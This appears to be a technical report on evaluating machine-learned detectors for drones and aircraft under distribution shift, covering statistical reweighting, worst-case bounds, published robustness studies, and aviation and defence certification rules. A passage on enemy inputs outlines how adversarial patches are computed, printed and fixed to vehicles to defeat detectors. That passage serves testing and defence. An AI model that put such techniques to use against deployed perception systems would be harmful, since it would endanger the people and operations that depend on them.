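Here the error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. The mission-weighted score is the special case in which x takes only a few listed values, such as day, dusk and night rain.

The identity requires covariate shift, so the right answer for a given picture must be the same in the field as in the test. Every kind of picture that occurs in the field must also have had some chance of occurring in the test, or the ratio has a zero in the denominator. Finally, x must include everything that affects the error rate, so weights based only on light and terrain will not correct for a dirty lens.

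Nobody can write down the density of aerial photographs, so analysts estimate the ratio. They can train a second model to distinguish test pictures from field pictures, using equal numbers of each and no vehicle labels. If this model gives a picture a 90% probability of coming from the field, the estimated ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If it can separate the two sets perfectly, the test pictures have too little in common with the field for reweighting to work.

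Uneven weights also reduce the amount of information in the test. A common approximation for the effective sample size is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Suppose a test has 950 pictures of vehicles in open country and 50 of vehicles in woodland, but in the field half the vehicles are in woodland. Each open-country picture gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53, and each woodland picture gets 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. The effective sample size is about 190. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) divides the effective sample size by the original sample size, which gives 19% here.

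The approximation can be optimistic because it ignores that results may vary more in some conditions than in others. If the detector finds 95% of vehicles in open country and 60% in woodland, the woodland results vary more and also carry the large weights. The weighted score is then only about as precise as one from 144 ordinary trials.

The weights can become far more uneven when there are many factors. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), a few examples, or even one, can dominate the result. The usual guarantees require the average squared ratio to be finite, and in practice it often isn't.

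One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. In the woodland example, taking the square root of each weight raises the effective sample size from 190 to about 718. But it also cuts woodland's share of the total weight from 50% to 19%, which raises the estimated detection probability from 77.5% to 88%. This compromise may be reasonable in training, where more stable weights can improve the model, but in a test it gives a more precise estimate for a mix of terrain that doesn't match the field.

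### Worst-case bounds

Testers who cannot estimate the ratio may still be able to limit the damage. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of cases. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For any error rate:

field error rate ≤ test error rate + d

If the test error rate is 2% and d is 0.1, at least 900 of every 1,000 field cases have a counterpart in the test. The remaining cases, at most 100, could all be failures. The shared cases can include at most 20 failures, because the test distribution produces only 20 per 1,000 cases. The field error rate could therefore be as high as 120 in 1,000, or 12%. This bound covers all three kinds of shift if d measures the difference between the test and field distributions of pictures paired with their right answers.

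Showing that d is large is much easier than showing that it is small. If night makes up 5% of the test and 30% of the field, d is at least 0.25, because the probability of night differs by that much. To show that d is below 0.1, testers would have to rule out a difference of 0.1 or more for every set of cases, including sets defined by details nobody recorded. A new camera that leaves a recognisable noise pattern in every picture could raise d to 1, even if the detector ignores the noise.

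The usual measure of concept shift is undefined when some field inputs never occur in the test data, because the test data has no answers for those inputs to compare with the field answers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) replaces this measure with one that remains well defined, derives an error bound that combines covariate and concept shift, and provides ways to estimate both shifts from samples.

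For rare failures, a limit on the density ratio is more useful than one on total variation. If no kind of case is more than B times as common in the field as in the test, then:

field error rate ≤ B × test error rate

Suppose testers have shown that the landing function fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. If no situation is more than B = 3 times as likely in the field as in the test, the field failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. If we know only that the total variation distance between the test and the field is at most 0.01, the field failure rate could be almost 11 in 1,000. The limit B is a strong assumption, however, and it fails if the field contains anything that could not have occurred in the test.

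### How far scores fall in practice

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, measured how a change in light affected a detector while keeping the test airports the same. They trained the detector on 1,000 real daytime pictures from 19 US airports, then tested it on 200 real daytime and 200 real night pictures from eight other airports. The detector scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines detection, precision and how well the boxes fit.

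Adding 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night pictures from a flight simulator to the training data recovered much of the loss. The night score rose to about 43, though the day score was then about 67. Chigot and colleagues do not give night scores for detectors whose simulated training pictures were all daytime, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the simulated night pictures. Each set of 200 pictures comes from only eight airports, but a fall of 43 points is still hard to attribute to chance.

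Bougacha and colleagues kept the flight positions the same and changed the software that generated the images. They trained each detector on images from one of five sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators, and tested it on all five. The detector trained only on the X-Plane simulator did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. A developer who tested only on X-Plane images would have missed the poor results.

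Geography can matter as much as light. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, trained six types of detector on satellite images from one setting and tested them on another. They also trained detectors on several settings and tested them on one left out of the training data. The table gives the range of relative falls in score across the six types:

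| Change of setting | Trained on one setting | Trained on several settings |
|---|---|---|
| Climate zone | 7–56% | 6–47% |
| Floods in the United States and India | 51–93% | Not tested |
| One hurricane to another | 53–86% | 25–81% |

In the worst case, the score was 25.5 out of 100 when the training and test pictures both came from US floods, and fell to 1.8 when they came from different countries. Some of the percentage falls are measured from very low scores. In the climate-zone tests, no detector trained on one zone scored more than 13.1 even in that zone. Training on several settings usually reduced the fall but never removed it.

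Smaller falls in accuracy are common in easier tasks. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three models on one collection of aerial photographs to classify scenes such as beaches. The models were 97% to 99% accurate on held-out pictures from that collection. On two other collections, their accuracy was 5 to 14 percentage points lower. Almansour and Tonguz caution that several things change at once in such comparisons, so the results do not show which change caused the loss.

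In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner compared eight large models for satellite images on 11 tasks and five types of shift, including changes of sensor, place and time. The models did about 20% worse on shifted data, whatever their size or training method. General-purpose vision models were about as robust as the satellite models.

Shift can also change which model is best. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models under increasingly severe simulated conditions, including cloud. By the third severity level, a model's rank on clean images poorly predicted its rank on degraded ones. A force that chooses between two detectors by their clear-day scores may therefore buy the one that performs worse in cloud.

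These studies compare datasets, often chosen because the researchers expected a difference, rather than a formal operational test with later use in the field. Testers therefore cannot estimate field performance by taking 20% off a test score. The studies show that a held-out test set from the same source as the training data can hide very large losses in performance. The best remedy is a new test under the expected field conditions, even a small one. If the drone finds 30 of 50 vehicles in the new region, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, which is enough to reject a claim that it finds 90%.

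### The Air Force model that was "confidently wrong"

Writers on military AI often tell the story of a US Air Force program that recognised targets well until the viewing angle changed. The earliest report appears to be Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by 13 December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed it.

According to Major General Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force intelligence official, whom the article quotes, the program's first data came from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. Its next data came from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. On these data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

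The sensor, the number of missiles and the angle all changed at once, so readers cannot tell from this account how much the angle contributed. Defense One does not name the program, cite a test report or say how many images were processed. It gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions. It also does not define accuracy, so a rate of 25% could mean that the system was guessing among four types of missile, or that it found one missile in four.

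Later accounts have changed the details. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), says that performance fell from 90% in good conditions to 25%. In the original report, 90% was the program's confidence, not its accuracy. Military Times writes that the program was about 25% accurate "in real conditions", but Simpson described data from a second sensor, not use in the field.

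The case is therefore a general's spoken recollection of one test, but it is plausible, and better-documented work supports both its lessons. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) cites earlier findings that models trained on satellite pictures taken from directly overhead do worse on pictures taken at an angle.

Lehmann and colleagues found that under the heaviest simulated cloud, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell to 15%, yet the models remained overconfident. The high confidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, because cloud that thick may hide the scene from anyone. A rule that rejected low-confidence answers would have rejected almost none of the models' answers. Two standard ways of correcting a model's confidence did not fix the problem. A third roughly halved the mismatch between confidence and accuracy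 under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean pictures. An operator should not rely on a confidence figure from a clear-day test as a warning of new conditions.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

Unlike snow, an enemy can deliberately put trucks where the detector is weakest. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists an adversary's response to friendly tactics among the reasons a model's performance changes over time. Reweighting requires a field distribution q(x), which in this case depends on what the enemy learns about the detector.

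An average test score gives little protection against an enemy who exploits a system's weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 2% of vehicles in a test, and all the missed vehicles are under one kind of net. If the enemy puts that net on every truck, the detector may miss all of them.

Decoys lower a detector's precision rather than its detection probability. Suppose an enemy places 50 inflatable trucks among ten real ones. If the detector still finds nine of the real trucks but also draws boxes around 35 of the decoys, its detection probability remains 90% while its precision falls to about 20%. A patrol that checks every box will make most of its trips to decoys.

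Game theory offers a way to score a system when the opponent can choose. Suppose a drone can carry either an ordinary camera or a thermal one, and the enemy can use nets that hide a truck's appearance or covers that hide its heat:

| Camera | Trucks detected under nets | Trucks detected under heat covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 90% |
| Thermal | 80% | 40% |

If past records show that the enemy used nets and heat covers equally often, the ordinary and thermal cameras each have an average detection score of 60%. But an enemy who knows that every drone carries an ordinary camera will use nets, which cut the score to 30%. If every drone carries a thermal camera, heat covers cut it to 40%. If the unit chooses at random, with an ordinary camera on 40% of flights and a thermal one on the rest, the drones will detect 60% of trucks on average whichever cover the enemy uses. This result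 holds only if the enemy doesn't know which camera is on a given flight and has no third kind of cover.

A third kind is the adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker computes to make a model miss an object or misclassify it. The attacker starts with a copy of the model, or a similar one, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to lower the model's score for the object. The result may look like meaningless coloured shapes to a person. The attacker can then print it and fix it to a truck's roof.

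An adversarial patch that works on a stored picture may fail outdoors, because the printer may not reproduce its colours, and distance, glare and camera angle change how it looks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) concerns the step from stored pictures to real objects, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) concerns patterns restricted to colours that real inks can produce. Testers can easily find candidate patches with digital attacks, but they need printed patches and real flights to learn whether the threat is practical.

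### What worst-case and red-team tests can show

A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends red teaming in simulation, especially when the government can test only the whole system and not the model inside it. The guidebook warns that machine-learning errors often include extreme outliers, particularly for inputs far from the centre of the training data, so a system with a good average score can still have an unacceptable worst case.

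One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Testers can then measure how serious it is with ordinary statistics, because a specified attack is another test condition. Suppose they fly the drone over 50 trucks with a printed patch and 50 without, in random order. If it finds 20 of the patched trucks and 45 of the others, the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates are about 26% to 55% and 78% to 97%. The patch clearly reduces detection of trucks like these, in the weather and at the heights of the test.

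A red team's success rate is much harder to interpret because its attacks are not a random sample of what an enemy will try. If 20 different attacks all fail, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of attacks succeed, but the formula assumes random sampling. A real enemy may have more time, a captured drone or a better idea, and will repeat whatever works.

A red-team result is therefore most useful when testers also report how long the team worked, what it knew about the model and what materials it could use. If a team without a copy of the model fails to fool the detector in two days, that is weak evidence that the detector would withstand an enemy who has captured a copy. Testers can run the exercise at several levels of access, from a team that sees only the drone's behaviour to one that has the full model. If only the team with the full model succeeds,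 protecting the model from capture becomes part of defending the detector.

Mathematical proof can show more than trials can about narrowly defined attacks. For some networks, a program can prove that no change to a given picture within a set limit, such as a slight change in each pixel's brightness, will alter the output. The proof covers every attack of that type on that picture, including ones no red team has thought of, but not a camouflage net, a decoy or a patch that changes some pixels completely.

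Developers can also train a model to do better in its worst cases, but the guidebook notes that this usually lowers average performance somewhat. A version that finds 88% of ordinary trucks and 70% of patched ones may be more useful in war than one that finds 92% and 40%, because it finds more trucks overall once more than about 12% of them carry patches. The red team should then attack the retrained version again, because a detector that has learned to ignore one patch may still miss trucks carrying a different one.

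## How have aviation's certification standards been adapted?

To approve a detector, an aviation authority needs an argument that the whole aircraft is safe, and the detector's test score is only part of that argument. The industry's standards for building the argument assume that people design each part by hand. Standards bodies and regulators are keeping most of this process and writing new rules for the steps that do not work for machine-learned parts.

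### Where a learned part enters the process

Developers of civil aircraft follow four main documents. ARP4754B covers the development of whole aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers methods for assessing their safety. DO-178C and DO-254 cover items, the individual pieces of software and electronic hardware. For the drone's emergency landing function, the work would go roughly as follows:

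1. Following ARP4761A, safety engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways the function could fail and classify each by its worst effect. Choosing an occupied spot, for example, is much worse than flying on to a spot further away.
2. Following ARP4754B, system engineers use this classification to set an assurance level. They also write requirements for the function and divide them among the camera, the computer and the software.
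3. Software and hardware teams develop their items under DO-178C and DO-254, as rigorously as the level demands.
4. The teams combine the items and test the function against its requirements. Safety engineers check whether the finished design meets the targets for each class of failure.

A learned detector causes the most trouble in the third step, because nobody can trace its parameters to requirements. The joint working group that published the 2021 gap analysis is therefore writing a standard for that step, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft at an FAA meeting, places the new standard between the system-level and item-level documents. Applicants must still carry out the hazard assessment, and the system-level standards do not change.

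### The machine-learning constituent

The draft introduces the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. In the drone, it would include the network and the code that resizes each picture for the network. The program that steers the drone to the chosen spot would be outside it and remain under DO-178C.

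This boundary lets engineers set and test requirements for the network and its data processing together. If the resizing code blurs small objects, the network may miss cars that it found during training, even though each piece of code works as its programmers intended. Testing the two pieces separately could miss the problem.

A constituent can contain several items, such as a network on its own chip and conventional code on a processor. It can also be part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger program. In both cases, its development centres on learning assurance, the planned evidence that a trained model will perform adequately on unseen data. The number of objectives depends on how badly a failure could affect safety.

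SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements are compatible if "correct" means meeting a requirement that includes an error rate. A detector that misses 2% of vehicles is then correct if its requirement allows 3%, and incorrect if it allows 1%. Safety engineers then have the difficult task of justifying the allowed rate.

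The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground equipment for air traffic control. It applies only to models that train on labelled examples and stop learning before use. It omits information security and human factors, which separate groups are studying.

### What the cap at level C concedes

Applicants may not use the draft for anything above assurance level C, the level for failures with major effects, or above the equivalent levels for ground equipment. Ground equipment has its own scales, SWAL and AL, on which 1 is the strictest level. EASA set a similar limit in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

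| Strictest level allowed | Aircraft | Ground, SWAL | Ground, AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ED-324, labelled data | C | 2 | 3 |
| EASA Issue 2, labelled data | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 2, unlabelled data | D | 4 | 5 |

The draft standard's limits agree with those in EASA's Issue 2 for aircraft but not for ground systems. Under Issue 2, EASA would not accept an air traffic control tool at SWAL 2 even if its developer followed the draft standard completely.

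EASA says it caps systems trained with labelled data because experience with the guidance is limited and there is a lack of ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The working group describes its own cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Both concede that the industry has no agreed body of evidence for a learned part whose failure could by itself cause a fatal accident, but neither cap implies that such a part would perform badly.

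Even at level C, a model's error rate is far higher than the safety target. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the detector makes a mistake in one picture in 1,000, it makes 36 mistakes an hour. A major failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 hours, so the rest of the system would have to stop all but one in 3.6 million of those mistakes from causing one. Combining successive pictures helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

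The cap also encourages designers to add conventional safeguards around the model. On its own, a detector that chooses landing spots could cause a fatal accident, so it would probably need level A or B. If engineers added a laser sensor with ordinary software that aborts the landing when anything is in the way, the aircraft would normally make a second attempt after the detector missed a car. ARP4754B lets engineers consider such independent protection when they assign levels. But EASA does not allow reductions for items inside a learned constituent, so a developer could not put two networks in one constituent and assign each a lower level because they check each other.

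Publication of ED-324 has been delayed repeatedly. An earlier version of the working group's EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the group was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's current *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives the group's next meeting as 7 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so applicants may have to apply the first edition without them for some months.

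### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance by extending its older definition of development assurance. Besides finding and correcting errors, developers must show that the learned part meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and "provides sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. EASA's process looks like a W because of its two rounds of verification:

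1. They turn the system's requirements into requirements for the constituent, define its operational design domain and set quality requirements for the data.
2. They collect, label and clean the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of model, a loss and performance targets, train the model, and compare versions on the validation data.
4. They verify the trained model on the test data, which completes the first V.
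5. They convert the model into software or hardware for the computer that will run it.
6. They verify the converted model on the same test data, then connect it to the sensors and the rest of the system and test it again. This completes the second V.
7. They check that the earlier verification was complete and that the data covered the design domain.

If the model fails in the fourth step, engineers may have to collect more data or change the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, so they may need a new one. The conversion can also change the model's results. Engineers often round a network's parameters to make it run faster, and if this affects its behaviour, they must treat the rounding as part of training and verify the rounded version in the fourth step. Existing hardware guidance also doesn't cover some features of graphics processors, such as operations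 whose timing or order can vary.

In the first step, EASA distinguishes the operating conditions for the whole system, called the operational domain, from those for the learned constituent, called the operational design domain. The drone might fly in snow even though its detector's domain excludes snow, as long as another part of the system takes over. The detector's domain also needs details that a mission planner would not usually list, such as image brightness and blur from vibration. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving the operational design domain from the operational domain and tracing the links between them.

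Many developers start with a pretrained network and adapt it with their own pictures. EASA allows this, but the adapted model must meet nearly all the same objectives as one trained from scratch. An applicant who buys a finished model must still build a test set for the intended use and prepare to deactivate any functions they don't need. Deactivation may be difficult in a network that uses the same parameters for every kind of object.

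### The objectives on data, generalisation and coverage

EASA writes its objectives as numbered sentences that begin "The applicant should". These are the main ones on data, generalisation and coverage:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set data requirements, including "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets" |
| DM-06 | "distribute the data into three separate data sets" that are independent enough to meet those requirements |
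| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements throughout data management |
| DM-08 | "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" |
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| LM-14 | "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set" |
| LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" |

ODD stands for operational design domain. None of these objectives contains a number. The required performance comes from the safety assessment, and applicants feed their test results back into it.

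For each objective, EASA also describes methods that it expects to accept. To show that data are representative, applicants must show that they sampled them independently and with the right frequencies. For simple properties, they can use standard statistical tests. Suppose a unit expects 60% of vehicles on open roads by day, 25% at the edge of woods by day and 15% at dusk, and a set of 1,000 pictures contains 640, 250 and 110 of these. A chi-square test compares the counts with the expected 600, 250 and 150:

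χ² = 40²/600 + 0²/250 + 40²/150 ≈ 13.3

Random sampling from the expected mix would produce a mismatch this large only about one time in 800, so the set is not representative. Even if the counts had matched perfectly, the test would not detect that all the dusk pictures came from one village. EASA acknowledges that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It suggests adding a program that assigns a high probability to data from the domain and a low one to data from outside it. To check that the data set is complete, applicants can divide the domain into cells and count the data in each, but EASA expects most cases to need extensive expert judgement.

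For generalisation, EASA wants a statement of this form:

P(generalisation gap < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the limit on the gap between the model's error rates in development and in operation, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Because bounds derived from training data are often too loose for large networks, EASA allows applicants to derive them from a large test set instead. That weakens LM-14, because checking a bound against the test set it came from adds no new evidence. A careful applicant would keep a second set for the check.

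LM-16 calls for performance results that cover all pairs of design-domain parameters, but EASA does not say how many tests each pair needs. The drone's 16-test covering array would include every pair, but it would test each one too few times to estimate a failure rate. Under DM-08, the test data must also cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", so the applicant and the authority have to agree on what is necessary.

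### What MLEAP tried on aviation tasks

MLEAP, the project that tested generalisation bounds, also looked for ways to meet several of EASA's other objectives, including those on data. The MLEAP consortium worked from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describe three test cases:

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | At most 10% of words wrong |
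| Finding damage to aircraft in pictures | 95% accuracy |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables with a model | Complete agreement with the tables |

The figures are targets, not measured results, and meeting them would not make a system safe. If 10% of words were wrong and the errors were independent, only about 35% of ten-word instructions would be completely correct. Counting wrong words also gives a wrong digit in an altitude the same weight as a wrong word in a greeting. Belkacem and colleagues similarly describe a gap between technical scores and what an industrial user needs to know.

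The project identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and drew on more than 80 references to find ways to assess data quality. The researchers tried promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation tasks. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech data did not help. No method could isolate the effect of even a few factors, and every method required expert interpretation.

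In the ACAS Xu data, some kinds of case are much rarer than others. Neither of the two methods tried to compensate for this imbalance clearly improved the model's performance on new data.

For the fourth and sixth steps of the W, EASA distinguishes stability, meaning steady performance under ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, from robustness under adverse conditions such as fog or a deliberate attack. MLEAP compared three ways of checking these properties. Statistical tests suit both but need large, carefully prepared datasets. Mathematical proofs give stronger guarantees, but usually only for small regions around particular inputs. Field trials and expert review are practical, but the researchers would consider relying on them only for systems whose failure has minor consequences. They recommend combining methods but set no pass mark for any of them.

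### From guidance to rules

The concept papers do not bind applicants by themselves. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for formal rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications written in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems trained on labelled or unlabelled data.

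EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have, separately from their assurance level. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. A detector that only draws boxes on a screen is at Level 1. A drone that picks a landing spot and lands there is at Level 2 if its operator can intervene, but at Level 3 if it has lost its radio link, because nobody can then override it.

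The November proposal and Issue 2 of the concept paper both stop at Level 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 3, which extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) says the draft also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. The consultation closed on 12 August.

Neither document had become a binding rule by autumn 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation, but had not yet issued it. For now, developers have a general list of expectations but no final rules for applying it in fields such as pilot training or airport equipment.

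### The FAA and the first certification projects

The FAA set out its own approach in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap separates learned systems, which engineers freeze before use, from learning systems, which keep changing in service, and it favours starting with low-risk uses and building on industry standards. Like EASA before it, the FAA took part in a joint flight study with Daedalean. The two authorities also work together, and Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop EASA's November proposal.

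In April 2022, after applicants proposed to put a neural network in an aircraft system, EASA issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*. This is a special condition, an extra requirement for features that the existing rules do not cover. It supplements the rules for small aeroplanes and requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of EASA's concept paper, including those on explaining the system's outputs and on ethics. The condition sets the terms on which EASA will judge a network but does not approve any network.

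Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on the cruising-altitude network. This agreement relies instead on existing requirements, a low assurance level and a conventional algorithm as the oracle. It too concerns the method of showing compliance and is not an approval of the finished function.

The EASA route requires more new evidence, but applicants can use it for functions that no conventional algorithm can check, such as recognising a runway in a picture. The Collins route is simpler but suits few perception tasks. ED-324 could give both authorities a common method up to level C, though neither can formally accept it until the working group publishes it.

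## What do defence test rules require?

Civil aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, but military testers also have to find out whether a system will work against an enemy. The main US rules for testing learned systems in this way are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual covers operational tests and live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. Its procedures are mainly for supervised learning, and it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

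### Four sets of data

Machine-learning engineers usually divide their data into three sets. The manual adds a fourth, which testers keep from the developer:

| Dataset | Who has it | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Cannot count as evidence of operational performance |
| Validation | Developer | Comes from the same population as the training data; helps engineers tune the model |
| Test | Developer and tester | May come from the same population; both sides use it to evaluate the finished model consistently |
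| Independent test | Tester only | Shares no instance with the other three and must represent real operations |

The shared test set lets the developer and the tester check whether they are measuring the same thing. If the developer of the vehicle detector reports 90% on it and the tester gets 84%, they may be counting detections differently or running different versions of the model. They can resolve the discrepancy before any flights take place.

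The rule against shared instances does not stop two video frames of one truck from being split between datasets, because the frames count as different instances. Testers should therefore separate the data by flight or location.

The independent set must represent operations but also include new kinds of examples, to show how the model performs when conditions change. Testers should report results for familiar and new examples separately, or weight them by the mission profile.

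### Adequacy measures without thresholds

Operational testers must define criteria for judging whether a test is adequate, and the manual gives two examples of what they might measure. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. The other is whether combinations of features found in the operating environment also occur in the dataset, which is close to combinatorial coverage.

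Neither measure has a target, and more diversity is not always better. Desert pictures differ greatly from training pictures of Norwegian forest, but a unit stationed in Norway would learn little from them. The second measure is more useful because it compares the data with the field, but it can count a pair of conditions as present after a single picture.

The manual also sets no minimum detection probability, confidence level or number of trials. It calls for the independent set to grow until it covers the relevant operating conditions "with statistical significance", but does not specify a hypothesis or a significance level. Two programmes could therefore report the same score of 90%, one from 50 vehicles and the other from 5,000, although the second result is far more precise.

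Systems need different levels of performance, so there is good reason not to set one figure for all of them. A detector that marks trucks for an operator may be useful if it finds 80% of them, while a system that chooses landing spots may need a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. EASA's objectives contain no performance figures either. But the manual could have required every plan to state the performance to be demonstrated, the confidence level and the number of independent trials. Without that requirement, much depends on the people who write and review the plan.

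### Access to the model and its data

The programme manager must give testers access to the training data, the accompanying descriptions and the model's technical specifications, so that they can compare the training data with their own. Testers also advise on contracts, so that the government can obtain the trained parameters and enough detail to check the developer's results. It is best to settle these terms before signing, because a company has less reason to hand over its data once it has won the contract.

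The tests must cover the whole system as well as the model. For example, if engineers compress a detection model to fit a drone's computer, testers have to consider how this changes its performance. They also evaluate whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the model, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

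Once the system is in the field, testers must support "timely detection of data drift", a change over time in the data the system receives. The manual does not define "timely" or an acceptable amount of drift. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger another operational test.

### Is the manual still in force?

The operational test office, DOT&E, announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". According to GAO, the department planned as of that month to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026.

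The manual is probably still in force in early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98, with no replacement. In July, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) directed programmes to follow that instruction and two of the manuals issued with it. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) A new edition could appear at any time. The Army and Navy expect to take until the end of 2027 to update their own test policies.

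### Guidebooks and the autonomous-weapons directive

In 2025, the Department of Defense issued two guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. Their advice is not binding on programmes. In the first, the department treats AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software and concentrates on machine learning. It recommends involving testers from the start, because engineers refine a model continually. It also recommends supplementing trials with mathematical proofs.

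It also advises testers to check that a requirement is testable in principle and that they would have the resources to test it. For example, if a draft contract requires the detector to miss fewer than one vehicle in 10,000, testers should object before anyone signs it, because showing this would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds a similar division in the rules for buying software. The department's instructions require a test strategy, but the measures specific to AI are in supplementary guidance from its Chief Digital and AI Office. A programme may therefore satisfy the instructions without using the more relevant guidance.

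Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The reconnaissance drone does not meet this definition, but it would if it carried a warhead and attacked the trucks it detected. The January 2023 edition requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Like the test manual, the directive sets no acceptable failure rate.

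### How MIL-STD-882 grades software

The department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), does not rely on a probability of software failure, because its drafters considered such probabilities too hard to determine. Engineers instead combine the severity of the worst possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The result is an index from 1, which demands the most work, to 5:

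| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards or an operator can intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another controller must complete the command | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
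| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they do not have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they do not have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

The index depends on what the software controls, so a neural network gets the same index as a hand-written program in the same role. If the drone has lost its radio link and could kill someone when it lands, its landing function has an index of 1. Engineers would then have to analyse the network's code, although they can learn very little from it about which landing spots the network will choose.

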